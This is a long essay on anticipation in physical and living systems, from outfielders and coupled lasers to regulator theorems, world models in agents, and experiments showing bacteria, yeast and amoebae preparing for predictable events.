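The systems theorist Daniel Dubois distinguished weak anticipation from strong anticipation. In weak anticipation, a system gets its predictions from a model, and these can be reliable despite the name. Stepp and Turvey's standard example is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. It predicts an object's next position from an equation of motion, then corrects the estimate with the next measurement. In strong anticipation, the future states are "anticipated from these systems themselves and not from models of these systems", in a passage from Dubois that Stepp and Turvey quote.

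Stepp and Turvey explain strong anticipation by a system's coupling to its surroundings. They think it must be common, because organs and cells, not just whole animals, prepare for events. A theorist who explains every case with an internal model has to explain how each model came to contain the right knowledge.

### Running to a place without calculating it

A baseball outfielder could catch a fly ball by estimating its speed and direction, working out where it will land, and running there. Stepp and Turvey describe another method, which goes back to a 1968 proposal by Seville Chapman. The fielder only has to watch how quickly the ball's image climbs.

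Suppose the ball leaves the bat at 20 metres a second upwards and 20 metres a second towards the fielder. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, it lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres from the bat. Imagine an upright screen one metre in front of the fielder's eyes. The height of the ball's image on the screen, in metres, is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him.

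| Where the fielder stands | Image after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m from the bat, too close | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 80 m, the right place | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 m, too deep | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The ball's image climbs steadily only if the fielder is in the right place to catch it. If the image speeds up, he should run back, and if it slows down, he should run in. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

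This strategy works even if the fielder knows nothing about gravity. Suppose he runs so that the ball's image climbs at a constant rate *c*, reaching height *ct* after *t* seconds. If the ball's height is *h*, his distance from it is always *h*/(*ct*). As the ball comes down, *h* shrinks to 0 while *ct* keeps growing, so the distance also shrinks to 0. This is true whatever path the ball takes, so wind doesn't matter as long as he can run fast enough.

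On an ordinary fly ball, a fielder who calculates where the ball will land and one who follows the acceleration cancellation rule would run in much the same way. To tell the two apart, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had people chase simulated balls in virtual reality in a 2009 study, and changed a ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Someone who relied on a mental model of normal flight should then have headed for the wrong place. The fielders ran as acceleration cancellation predicts. Their paths fit neither the mental model nor a rival rule, in which a fielder runs so that the ball's image traces a straight line.

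This is good evidence against the idea that fielders work out the landing place from how balls normally fly, but weaker evidence against the idea that they have a model and constantly correct it. In 2016 Boris Belousov and colleagues gave a simulated catcher a model of the ball's flight and calculated the best way for it to run. When it had time to keep watching the ball, it ran much as the known rules of thumb prescribe. When it lacked that time, it ran to where it predicted the ball would land. People may do both, since an outfielder who turns his back on a deep fly ball cannot be using the sight of it to steer.

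### A laser that runs ahead of another

Stepp and Turvey's other main example involves nothing alive. A transmitter laser sends some of its light back into itself through a loop that delays the light by a time τ. It also shines straight into a receiver laser. If *x* and *y* describe the states of the transmitter and the receiver, and a dot means a rate of change, then

*ẋ*(*t*) = −*a x*(*t*) − *b* sin *x*(*t* − τ)

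*ẏ*(*t*) = −*a y*(*t*) − *b* sin *x*(*t*)

The constant *a* is positive, so the first term pulls each laser's state back towards 0. The second term is the effect of the transmitter's light, which reaches the receiver at once but returns to the transmitter only after a delay τ.

At a time τ later, the transmitter's equation is

*ẋ*(*t* + τ) = −*a x*(*t* + τ) − *b* sin *x*(*t*)

Its last term is now the same as the receiver's. Let *g*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − *x*(*t* + τ), which is the gap between the receiver's present state and the transmitter's state τ later. Subtracting this equation from the receiver's cancels the sines and leaves *ġ* = −*a g*, so

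*g*(*t*) = *g*(0) e^(−*at*)

If *a* is 1 and the gap starts at 8, the gap shrinks to about 0.05 after five units of time. From then on, the receiver does almost exactly what the transmitter will do τ later.

This works even when the transmitter is chaotic, meaning that a small error in measuring its state would soon make a forecast very inaccurate. In 2001, S. Sivaprakasam and colleagues coupled two real lasers in this way and recorded the receiver leading the transmitter.

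The receiver can lead because the transmitter's future depends partly on light already travelling round its loop, and the receiver gets that light early. Similarly, if the sun set an hour sooner on a second greenhouse, that greenhouse would be an hour ahead of the first without cooling any faster. For the same reason, the receiver cannot get more than τ ahead, and if someone knocks the transmitter, the receiver will not show the effect in advance.

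In organisms, the delay often lies in the system that has to keep up. Stepp and Turvey therefore describe a more general arrangement:

*ẏ*(*t*) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *k*(*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ))

The function *f* describes how the follower would change if left alone, and *k* is the strength of the coupling. The coupling adjusts the follower according to the difference between the leader's present state and the follower's past state. If that difference falls to zero, *y*(*t* − τ) equals *x*(*t*), so *y*(*t*) equals *x*(*t* + τ).

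A follower can get ahead of its leader this way even if *f* is 0. Suppose *x* is the greenhouse temperature, which is falling by 3 °C an hour, the delay τ is one hour and *k* is 1.25 per hour. The follower settles into falling at the same rate, so the difference in brackets must be −3/1.25, or −2.4 °C. This means that an hour ago the follower was 2.4 °C above the air's present temperature. It has fallen 3 °C since, so it is now 0.6 °C below the air, and it reaches 15 °C twelve minutes before the air does. But if the delay were an hour and twenty minutes, the follower's swings would grow without limit. In a simulation, Stepp and Turvey found that a follower can also anticipate wrongly when the leader changes abruptly.

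### Is the receiver a model of the transmitter?

One objection is that the receiver is itself a model of the transmitter, since it obeys nearly the same equation and passes through the same states. Stepp and Turvey can reply that a follower need not resemble its leader this closely. In another simulation, a simple two-variable oscillator ran ahead of a chaotic three-variable system, and the greenhouse follower contains no equation for how air cools. But a close match makes the lead more reliable, and the two lasers match closely.

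Stepp and Turvey's better reply is that resemblance is not enough to make something a model. They borrow a test from the philosopher Ronald Giere, who held that a model is something someone uses to represent something else for a purpose. A fielder who calculates where the ball will land uses mechanics to represent its flight. Stepp and Turvey deny that a fielder who follows the image uses its steady climb to represent being on the right course. They argue that representation goes only one way, whereas the image climbs steadily if and only if the fielder is on the right course.

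That last step is doubtful. The height of the mercury in a thermometer and the temperature also determine each other, yet people use the mercury to represent the temperature and not the reverse. The relation is one-way because of how people use it. So the test is a good one, but its result depends on use, and symmetry can't settle it.

By this test, the receiver laser is not a model, because nothing in the apparatus uses it to get information about the transmitter. If an engineer connected the receiver to a shutter that closed just before each bright flash from the transmitter, the device would use the receiver as a model of the transmitter, though the lasers would behave as before. The same coupling can therefore be strong anticipation in one device and part of weak anticipation in a larger one.

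The shutter example also involves behaviour that suits a later event, which the laser example lacks. Stepp and Turvey count one thing as anticipating another if it stays ahead of it in phase. The receiving laser meets that standard, but like a falling barometer, it predicts a later event without preparing for it. The outfielder is the better example of anticipation without a model, although the evidence about him is less tidy than the mathematics of the lasers.

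Some theorists expect a full internal representation to work when the thing it stands for is absent. The receiver fails this test because its state decays to 0 without the transmitter's light. Daily rhythms are harder to classify. Many organisms maintain them in constant light or darkness, which suggests an internal model of the day. Stepp and Turvey answer that a follower cut off from its leader can also continue for a while before it drifts. In chickens kept in constant red light, the rhythms of heart rate, activity and body temperature do drift, and they become unsynchronized with one another. Still, a body clock that keeps time for weeks on its own, and that the body uses to time its preparations, comes close to being a model of the day.

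### What the regulator theorems prove

Those who think control always needs a model can cite a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. In their set-up, a regulator chooses an action for each state of the system, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, which is 0 when the outcome is always the same.

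Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is narrower than its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem applies only to the simplest of the best regulators and assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Such a regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its actions are a simplified copy of the system's states. A regulator that chose at random between two equally good actions would be just as successful without being a model in this sense. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem does not cover every good regulator.

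"Good" and "model" also have weaker meanings here than in ordinary use. How good a regulator is depends on the entropy of its results, which is 0 both for the thermostat that let the greenhouse fall to 12 °C on all three evenings and for the forecasting controller that held it at 15 °C. The printed list counts as a model because it matches each starting temperature with a switch-on time, although it forecasts nothing.

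Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's 1976 internal model principle is a separate result about feedback. Suppose a room needs 2 kilowatts of heat to hold its temperature, and a controller supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree below 20 °C. The room settles at 18 °C, because the controller would supply no heat at 20 °C. A better controller keeps raising the power while the room is too cold, then holds it steady. It brings the room to exactly 20 °C, and returns it there if someone leaves a window open. To cancel a heat loss that rises and falls every 24 hours, it would need a part that could itself oscillate every 24 hours.

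Francis and Wonham proved that this holds for linear systems in general. A feedback controller that removes the error completely, and still does so when the system it controls changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a steady loss of heat, the part that holds the power steady is such a copy. So the controller has to reproduce the disturbance's pattern over time, but it need not contain anything like a picture of the room or the weather. The light-wired heater has no feedback, so the theorem does not cover it, and it does go wrong when the evening changes.

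### The results of 2025

Virgo and colleagues wanted to explain why artificial life researchers had built so many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their own theorem covers every regulator, but it uses a different definition of a model. An observer first decides which states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combined states that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it.

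Suppose a thermostat switches on at 19 °C and off at 22 °C, in a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat and room cycle through six combinations: on at 19, 20 and 21, then off at 22, 21 and 20. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 °C. After another minute of heating, the possible temperatures are 20, 21 and 22. If the sensor does not signal 22, only 20 and 21 remain, which is consistent with the belief assigned to "on". If it does, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief assigned to "off" includes 22.

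Any agent that stays within a set of good states can be interpreted as having beliefs, though these may be trivial. A regulator with only one internal state has one belief, that things are somewhere in the good range, and never revises it. Under this interpretation, the apparent counterexamples from artificial life are not counterexamples. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs are part of the observer's description, much as Dennett thought goals were, though real patterns in the system make the description possible. If such beliefs are enough to meet Rosen's requirement, the tree and the light-wired heater could meet it too.

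Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result about more capable agents, those that do nearly as well as the best possible agent on a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps. Such an agent receives a goal, sees the complete state of its surroundings and chooses an action. They showed that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its surroundings respond to its actions.

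Suppose a robot on ice moves forward three times in four when it tries to. An experimenter asks it either to succeed more than 60 times in 100 attempts or to succeed at most 60 times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. It chooses "more than 60". When she raises the number to 90, it chooses "at most 90". By finding the number at which its choice changes, she learns that its chance of moving forward on each attempt is about 0.75.

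The theorem limits how wrong the estimate can be. If *P* is the true probability, *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the robot, with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.065. With two steps it would be 0.65, which is almost useless. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can extract any such information from the choices of an agent that is perfect at immediate goals but need not be good at longer ones.

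The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many goals on request, so it does not show that anticipation in general needs a model. A tree that does one thing when the days shorten is not such an agent. For a general agent, the theorem shows that its choices taken together contain the information in a model, not that the agent has a separate part that makes forecasts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for many different things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as containing one implicitly.

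### A model of the world is not a goal

None of these results shows that a regulator represents a goal. In Virgo and colleagues' work, the observer specifies which states are good. In Richens and colleagues' work, the experimenter supplies the goal, and the model she recovers describes the effects of the robot's actions, not which outcomes it should seek. The same knowledge of the ice would help the robot whether it was trying to move forward or stay where it was.

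In the forecasting controller, the grower can change the model and the goal separately. Changing the stored 15 °C to 18 °C gives it a new goal but doesn't change its forecasts. If she changes the cooling rate in its model from 3 °C an hour to 6 °C, it switches the heater on 40 minutes before sunset on an ordinary evening, when 20 would have been enough, but its goal is still 15 °C.

A system can have an internal model or a represented goal without having the other. A machine that calculates the tides has a model but no goal. An outfielder who uses the ball's image to guide his running wants to catch the ball, and presumably represents catching it, but he doesn't need a model of its flight. So even if Rosen were right that every anticipating system contains a model, it would not follow that every anticipating system has a represented goal.

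### Structural coupling and language models

In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, Soto-Astorga and Letelier try to combine Rosen's theory with Humberto Maturana's idea of structural coupling, the long process in which an organism and its surroundings change each other until they fit. For example, early bacteria that released oxygen poisoned many of their competitors, but they also created the conditions in which later organisms came to depend on oxygen. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that organisms become anticipatory through this process. In their account, the model is the cell's regulatory network. They class the result as strong anticipation because the network is part of the living cell and cannot be detached from it.

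Soto-Astorga and Letelier also revise Rosen's standard of success. Rosen compared a prediction with a world that the organism's actions don't affect, but organisms alter what they predict. People who cross a lawn by a worn path expect firm ground there, and walking on it keeps it firm. The revised standard therefore requires a fixed point, meaning that the actions a model selects must produce a world in which the model still works. It also requires the organism to preserve its own organisation. This improves on Rosen's standard, but Soto-Astorga and Letelier leave open when such fixed points exist and whether they are stable.

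Their argument that the regulatory network predicts is weaker, because it relies on speed, and a system can respond quickly without predicting anything. They point out that signals inside a cell take milliseconds to seconds and changes in gene activity take minutes, while the relevant surroundings change over minutes to hours. But the metal strip in a thermostat also bends much faster than a room cools, and it only responds to the present temperature. To show that a cell anticipates an event, an experimenter has to find preparations that begin before the event, which biologists have tried to do with single cells.

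Soto-Astorga and Letelier conclude that large language models are "reactive" in Rosen's sense because fixed rules compute their next state from earlier ones. This sense differs from the one in which the thermostat only reacts. It covers the receiver laser, even though that laser runs ahead, and a computer running a weather forecast. Stepp and Turvey accept that every strongly anticipatory system is purely reactive at some level of description. The criterion therefore does not separate language models from the systems that both sides call anticipatory.

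Rosen had a further reason for thinking that organisms are different. Rosen (1985), in *On Information and Complexity*, argues that an anticipatory system must be "complex", meaning that no single set of states and laws can describe it completely. This is hard to reconcile with his own definition, because the forecasting controller is an ordinary mechanism that contains a predictive model and acts on the model's predictions. Soto-Astorga and Letelier would also exclude the controller, since they hold that no computation is physically tied to its surroundings in the right way.

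They also describe a language model as a statistical summary of past text rather than a model that runs ahead of reality. But a summary of the past can yield predictions, as a tide table does, and researchers have found signs of planning in some language models. Such a system also does more than respond to a world it is given, since each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next and may change what a reader does.

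A language model does lack the organisation that Soto-Astorga and Letelier think an organism must preserve. As on theories of closure, this is a good reason to deny that the model predicts for its own sake, but not to deny that it anticipates. The forecasting controller does not maintain itself either, and it still turns on the heat before the greenhouse gets cold.

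## Telling anticipation from reaction in single cells

An engineer can read the forecasting controller's program and see that it switches the heater on because it forecasts cold. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has no written program to read. When it warms from 25 °C to 37 °C, it turns down genes it uses for breathing oxygen, even when oxygen is plentiful. This could be a side effect of heat, or preparation for the inside of an animal, where it is warm and oxygen soon runs out. We can't tell which just by watching the bacterium warm up.

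### Three tests

An experimenter who suspects that a response is a preparation can look for three things:

- Early cost: the response begins before the event, and until the event comes the cell would do better without it. A response that helps at once may just be a reaction to present conditions.
- Omission: the response still comes when the experimenter leaves the event out, so the event cannot be what sets it off.
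- Fading: the response weakens, in the cell's lifetime or over generations, once the cue stops predicting the event.

The light-wired greenhouse heater shows early cost because it burns fuel before the plants need heat, and it passes the omission test whenever a thunderstorm sets it off. It can't pass the fading test by itself, but the grower would presumably rewire it if dim light stopped being a sign of cold. Fading is therefore evidence about whatever made the link between cue and response, as well as about the device.

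Yeast can start preparing early for a change in food, and grow more slowly as a result, without forecasting anything. Given a mixture of glucose and galactose, it eats the glucose first, and most strains then grow slowly for some hours while they switch to galactose. Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, found that this lag ranged from zero to nine hours across 43 strains. One strain with a short lag began switching on its galactose genes three hours before the glucose ran out, while one with a long lag began 1.7 hours after. Starting early shortened the lag but slowed growth while glucose remained.

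The strains that prepared earliest for galactose were responding to how much of each sugar was present, not calculating when the glucose would run out. When Wang and colleagues measured cells in a mixture that was low in glucose but not yet changing much, these strains again had their galactose genes most strongly switched on.

### Warmth as a sign of low oxygen

*E. coli* moves between soil or water and the guts of mammals. When a mammal swallows it, the temperature rises at once and the oxygen falls later. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, reasoned that a bacterium could use the rise in temperature as a signal that oxygen will soon fall.

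The researchers grew the bacteria in tanks with separate control of temperature and oxygen, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. Warming the bacteria at 18 per cent dissolved oxygen changed gene activity in a similar way to removing the oxygen. The correlation between the changes was 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The changes from removing oxygen had a correlation of only 0.11 with those from salt stress and −0.06 with those from ultraviolet light, so this was not a general stress response.

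Next they reversed the natural order, so that oxygen rose or fell 40 minutes after the temperature did. They varied the length of each phase at random so that the bacteria could not adapt to a fixed rhythm. In fewer than a hundred generations, the population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions increased by more than half. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the response to warming and the response to low oxygen was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one.

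The chemistry of the cell does not force warmth and low oxygen to have the same effect. It is less clear that the link between them arose as a preparation. Reversing the order made the link harmful, and natural selection would remove a harmful link just as readily whether it began as an accident or as a preparation. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also admit that some unknown feature of the bacterium's life in the wild could explain the link.

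Another of their results fits anticipation rather badly. Removing oxygen switched on genes that protect against heat, but a bacterium has already warmed up by the time it reaches the airless part of the gut. Perhaps warmth and low oxygen are each signs of being inside an animal, and either one triggers the whole response. In *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, Brunke and Hube (2014) call such a linked response coordinate regulation when the conditions occur together, and adaptive prediction when one follows the other. They concede that the two are hard to distinguish, and that coordinate regulation could evolve into adaptive prediction.

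### Lactose before maltose

A response that works in only one direction is better evidence of anticipation. In the gut, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose some hours before the sugar maltose. A bacterium that prepares should therefore switch on its maltose genes when it meets lactose, but should not switch on its lactose genes when it meets maltose. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) report this pattern in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, and Mitchell (2009) gives the details in his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*. Lactose switched the maltose genes on to a little over a third of full activity, on average, while maltose had no effect on the lactose genes.

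To see whether this helped the bacteria, Mitchell grew some on glycerol with lactose and others on glycerol alone for three hours, then moved equal numbers of each to maltose. Two and a half hours later, the population that had grown with lactose was about 4 per cent larger. Lactose is also food, so he repeated the experiment but moved both groups to glycerol instead, and the advantage was only 1 per cent. Earlier exposure to maltose gave no advantage on lactose, and earlier exposure to galactose or sucrose gave none on maltose.

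Mitchell then examined three lines of bacteria that had lived for 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose. In all three, lactose now had much less effect on the maltose genes. The bacteria could still grow on maltose, and maltose still switched the genes on, so it was specifically the early response to lactose that had weakened.

This is a fairer version of the fading test than reversing the order, because the only disadvantage of preparing was the burden of preparing itself. If that burden is enough to wear the link away in 500 generations, some benefit must have offset it in the wild, and a head start on maltose is the obvious candidate. The argument assumes that preparing is as much of a burden in a gut as in a flask.

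### Yeast in the wine vat

Yeast in fermenting grape juice encounters heat, then alcohol, and finally oxidative stress. Oxidative stress is damage from reactive forms of oxygen, which the cells produce once they start to burn the alcohol. Mitchell exposed yeast to a mild dose of one stress and then a severe dose of another. The table shows the number of cells that survived divided by the number that survived without the mild dose.

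| Mild stress first | Severe heat | Severe alcohol | Severe oxidative stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 31.4 | 4.0 | 45.5 |
| Alcohol | 3.1 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
| Oxidative stress | 1.5 | less than 0.1 | 18.4 |

Heat protected the yeast against later oxidative stress, but oxidative stress hardly protected it against later heat. Heat even prepared the yeast for severe oxidative stress better than mild oxidative stress did. The asymmetry between heat and alcohol was much weaker, at 4.0 against 3.1.

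However, *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* points out that heat makes yeast cells produce more reactive oxygen. Yeast that turns on its defences when it gets hot may therefore be reacting to damage that has already started. The article argues that this is probably not the whole explanation, because heat does not trigger these defences in a related yeast, *Candida albicans*. Mitchell's evidence is more direct. He tested 29 strains, each lacking one of the genes that heat switches on early. About 65 per cent were more sensitive than normal yeast to oxidative stress, and none was significantly more sensitive to heat. These genes seem to do little for the yeast until oxidative stress arrives, although another gene might compensate for the missing one during heat.

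The evidence so far depends on reconstructing an evolutionary history that nobody observed. An experimenter can instead create a new link between two events and see whether cells evolve to use it. Mitchell tried this with *E. coli*, following maltose with either heat or lactose in 113 cycles over nearly four months, and found no sign that the cells had evolved a new link. The experiment in *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) succeeded with yeast, using caffeine, which was harmless at the dose given, as a cue for a toxin. Between rounds, the yeast had to make its own uracil, one of the building blocks of RNA, and this requirement weeded out mutants that resisted the toxin all the time. According to the Institute for Systems Biology's *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (2017), the yeast came to use caffeine as a warning in as few as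 50 generations. We know why this link evolved because the experimenters arranged for caffeine to predict the toxin.

### Where the expectations come from

Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, looked for anticipation more systematically. They took seven foods unevenly spread along the gut, worked out which genes each food should switch on if the bacteria anticipate the next one, and compared these predictions with the genes' measured activity. The results matched 67 per cent of the expected anticipatory responses.

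That figure depends on a rough map of the gut. Rai and colleagues pooled measurements from several earlier studies, rescaled them and fitted smooth curves. For foods nobody had measured, they used the amount or activity of an enzyme as a substitute. Errors in the map could hide a real anticipatory response or make a coincidence look like one. If a food can only turn a set of genes up or down, random responses would match half the time, so 67 per cent is not far above chance. The match was better, at 83 per cent, for foods with similar distributions in the gut, but a bacterium needs no foresight in those cases.

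One mismatch was that the sugar galactose turns down the maltose genes. According to the map, galactose is plentiful near the start of the gut and maltose near the end, so galactose should switch these genes on. Rai and colleagues treated bacteria with a chemical that causes mutations and found some mutants in which galactose switched these genes on. In competition with the parent strain, the mutants' fitness was 12 to 20 per cent lower, even when maltose arrived an hour after galactose. They concluded that the bacteria had never evolved this preparation because it lowers fitness too much.

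That may be true, but the mutants are weak evidence for it. The chemical causes mutations throughout the genome, so other mutations could have slowed their growth. The explanation also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a food switches on the genes for the next one, that counts as anticipation, and if it doesn't, the failure can be put down to anticipation slowing growth too much. That effect on growth would have to be measured independently, in conditions like those of a gut, before it could explain why a food didn't switch on the genes.

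Galactose also complicates Mitchell's argument. He counted its failure to help bacteria on maltose as evidence that they respond only to the right cue. But if galactose also comes before maltose in the gut, the bacteria are ignoring a right cue. One study treats this result as support for anticipation and the other treats it as an exception, and they can't both be correct. It is hard to say which study is right until someone measures more carefully what a bacterium encounters as it passes through the gut.

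### Slime mould and a missing cold spell

In these experiments on bacteria and yeast, any learning took place over generations. A single cell might also learn a pattern within its own lifetime, and the simplest pattern to give it is a stimulus repeated at regular intervals.

Some microbes follow a daily rhythm. Certain photosynthetic cyanobacteria also capture nitrogen, using an enzyme that oxygen disables. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes how they photosynthesise by day and begin making the enzyme just before dark. Their ancestors lived with the cycle of day and night for a very long time, so it would be more surprising if a cell could follow a new rhythm invented by an experimenter.

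Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, tested for anticipation in *Physarum*, a slime mould that crawls as one large cell with many nuclei. They made its surroundings cold and dry three times at regular intervals. Each spell lasted ten minutes, according to Barone (2008), in *Slime Molds Show Surprising Degree of Intelligence*, and the interval was between 30 and 90 minutes. The slime mould slowed down every time. The researchers then kept conditions warm and damp, and saw it slow down again when the next cold spell would have come.

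Depending on the interval, 35 to 60 per cent of the slime moulds slowed at the first missing spell. About 10 per cent slowed at all three, and 40 per cent at none.

The experimenters favour an explanation that involves no forecast. BioEd Online reports that they think the cell contains many chemical oscillators running at different speeds. Regular cold spells would bring the oscillators with a matching speed into step, and these would stay in step for a while after the spells stopped. Their calculations also fit the observation that a single cold spell could bring the rhythm back after the slime mould had stopped slowing down.

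### Blue light and *Amoeba proteus*

Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, looked for the same ability in a smaller and faster cell. *Amoeba proteus* moves by streaming its contents forward and nearly stops under blue light. The researchers kept 21 amoebae in the dark, one at a time, and filmed them in infrared light. Each amoeba received four exposures to blue light of 10 or 20 seconds, separated by dark periods of 60 to 100 seconds, depending on the cell. The researchers then kept filming in the dark for as long as three more exposures would have taken at the same intervals.

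Mueller and colleagues measured streaming by following crystals inside the cell. The table gives the median speed in micrometres per second.

| | 20 seconds before | During | 20 seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | 24.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Fourth exposure | 20.4 | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| First omitted exposure | 23.3 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Second omitted exposure | 22.9 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Third omitted exposure | 25.5 | 23.7 | 22.0 |

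At the first omitted light exposure, the amoebae still slowed by about 30 per cent. Their speed was lower than at any time in the three minutes before the experiment began. By the second omission, the group as a whole no longer slowed.

Mueller and colleagues also report that 19 of the 21 individual cells (90.5 per cent) slowed by more than 20 per cent at the first omission. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure compares the slowest three seconds or so of each exposure period with the cell's median speed beforehand, and the slowest moment in any period is likely to be below the median. In the two periods they examined before any blue light, 5 and 8 of the 21 cells passed the same mark. Nineteen is still far more than that, but at the second omission only 8 cells passed, the same number as in one of the periods before the light.

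Six cells passed at all three omissions, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that about a third of the amoebae remembered the rhythm for several minutes. If cells passed by chance as often as they did before the light, about two of the 21 would have passed at both later omissions. Six is more than that, but it is a small number to base a claim about memory on.

The people who measured the films also knew which part of the experiment they were looking at, and Mueller and colleagues say that blinding was not possible. This matters because someone had to choose which crystals to follow, and a person who expects a cell to slow down may choose slower ones. Two people who measured the same 29 clips agreed well (correlation 0.875), but they could have shared that expectation. The omitted exposures and the period before the light were both dark, so it seems a colleague could have shuffled those clips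 and removed the labels.

Even if the slowing is real, it could be the remains of a rhythm, as when a child's swing keeps moving after the pushes stop. Mueller and colleagues suggest looking for such a rhythm in actin, the protein skeleton that the amoeba constantly builds and takes apart. In another amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, this skeleton responds most strongly when stimulated about every 20 seconds.

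This explanation competes with anticipation only if the amoeba has a fixed rhythm of its own that a flash of light merely starts. The slowing would then carry no information about when the next flash is due. If the rhythm instead takes on the timing of the flashes, it does carry that information and so is a prediction, however quickly it dies away. The amoebae slowed about equally often after short and long dark periods, which favours a rhythm that adjusts, but only four to eight cells were tested with each dark period, too few for a proper comparison. Giving some amoebae a single flash and others four flashes at irregular intervals would help to separate the two explanations.

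It is also unclear whether slowing down on time helps the amoeba. On average, the cells moved at normal speed in the 20 seconds before the missing flash was due, so they slowed when the light would have slowed them anyway. Nobody has shown that an amoeba suffers less from the light if it slows without waiting for it. Until someone does, the experiment is evidence of prediction but not yet of behaviour that suits a later event.

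"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) found no evidence that an amoeba can extrapolate the path of a moving source. These results do not contradict that remark, which was about predicting where something will be, because they concern predicting when something will happen. Mueller and colleagues' lamp lit the whole dish evenly and never moved, so there was no path to extrapolate.

### The trigger and the reason for the link

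A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the cells only react to present conditions, not to events that have not happened yet. The bacterium responds to the warmth around it, and the amoeba, if the rhythm explanation is right, responds to the state of its own chemistry.

A simulation by Tagkopoulos and colleagues shows how reactions to present conditions can together produce a well-timed preparation. They let networks of simulated genes and proteins mutate and compete. Food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not if both came together. In the fittest network, one of the signals produced a protein that started the making of the food-gathering protein but blocked the final step. When the signal ended, the blocking protein quickly broke down, and the food-gathering protein was ready as the food arrived. Each step depends only on the molecules present at the time.

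The sceptic is right that warmth triggers the response, and this explains why a bacterium turns down its genes for using oxygen on a particular occasion. It does not explain why warmth has that effect rather than none or the opposite one. If the evolutionary account is correct, warmth has that effect because low oxygen followed it in the lives of earlier bacteria, and those that responded early left more descendants. The same bacterium can therefore both react to warmth and anticipate low oxygen.

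This also limits what anyone can learn by watching a cell. A bacterium whose link arose by accident last week would pass the early-cost and omission tests as well as one whose link is ancient. The two differ only in their history, and experimenters get evidence about that by seeing when a link appears and fades in populations. In the amoeba, any such history lasts a few minutes and belongs to the individual cell. In the Weizmann Institute's *Bacteria can plan ahead*, the geneticist Yitzhak Pilpel said that in microbes "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning".

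Deans prefers to call such responses "anticipatory" rather than "predictive" because "anticipatory" suggests purpose. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, more carefully distinguishes two senses of anticipation. In the broad, biological sense, an organism anticipates if it changes its behaviour because one thing usually follows another, and its goals may be implicit in what it needs to stay alive. In the narrow, human sense, the expectation and the goal must be explicit to the agent.

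Philosophers who explain functions by past selection can fully accept the bacterium's response to warmth as teleological. For them, it is *for* coping with low oxygen, as a heart is for pumping. Mayr could accept it too, since warmth would start an evolved program. Theorists of self-maintenance can accept it only by appealing to earlier generations, as with the seedling in its first autumn. The amoeba is harder for all of them. Its response to a new rhythm has no evolutionary history of its own, so they would have to show that amoebae evolved a general ability to pick up rhythms, or that a few minutes of stimulation can count as selection.

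Someone who thinks a goal must be represented will say that the bacterium has a useful response but no goal. Those who look for goals in behaviour have little reason to disagree, because the warmed bacterium turns down the same genes whether or not the oxygen falls, and tries nothing else. The bacterium would not count as an agent under active inference either, since nothing in these experiments suggests that it compares possible actions. Strong anticipation, which needs no internal model, describes the slime mould's rhythm quite well, but it explains how a system anticipates events, not what purpose the anticipation serves.

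A follower of Dennett can choose between descriptions of a bacterium by how well they predict what it does. For a single cell, "it turns down these genes when it warms up" works at least as well as "it expects the oxygen to run out", and it also works in a tank full of oxygen. But someone who supposes that the response is there to prepare for low oxygen would expect it to weaken after a few dozen generations in which oxygen follows warmth, and no one could predict this from the rule about warmth alone. On this view, the purpose is more useful for predicting how the population will evolve than what any one cell will do.

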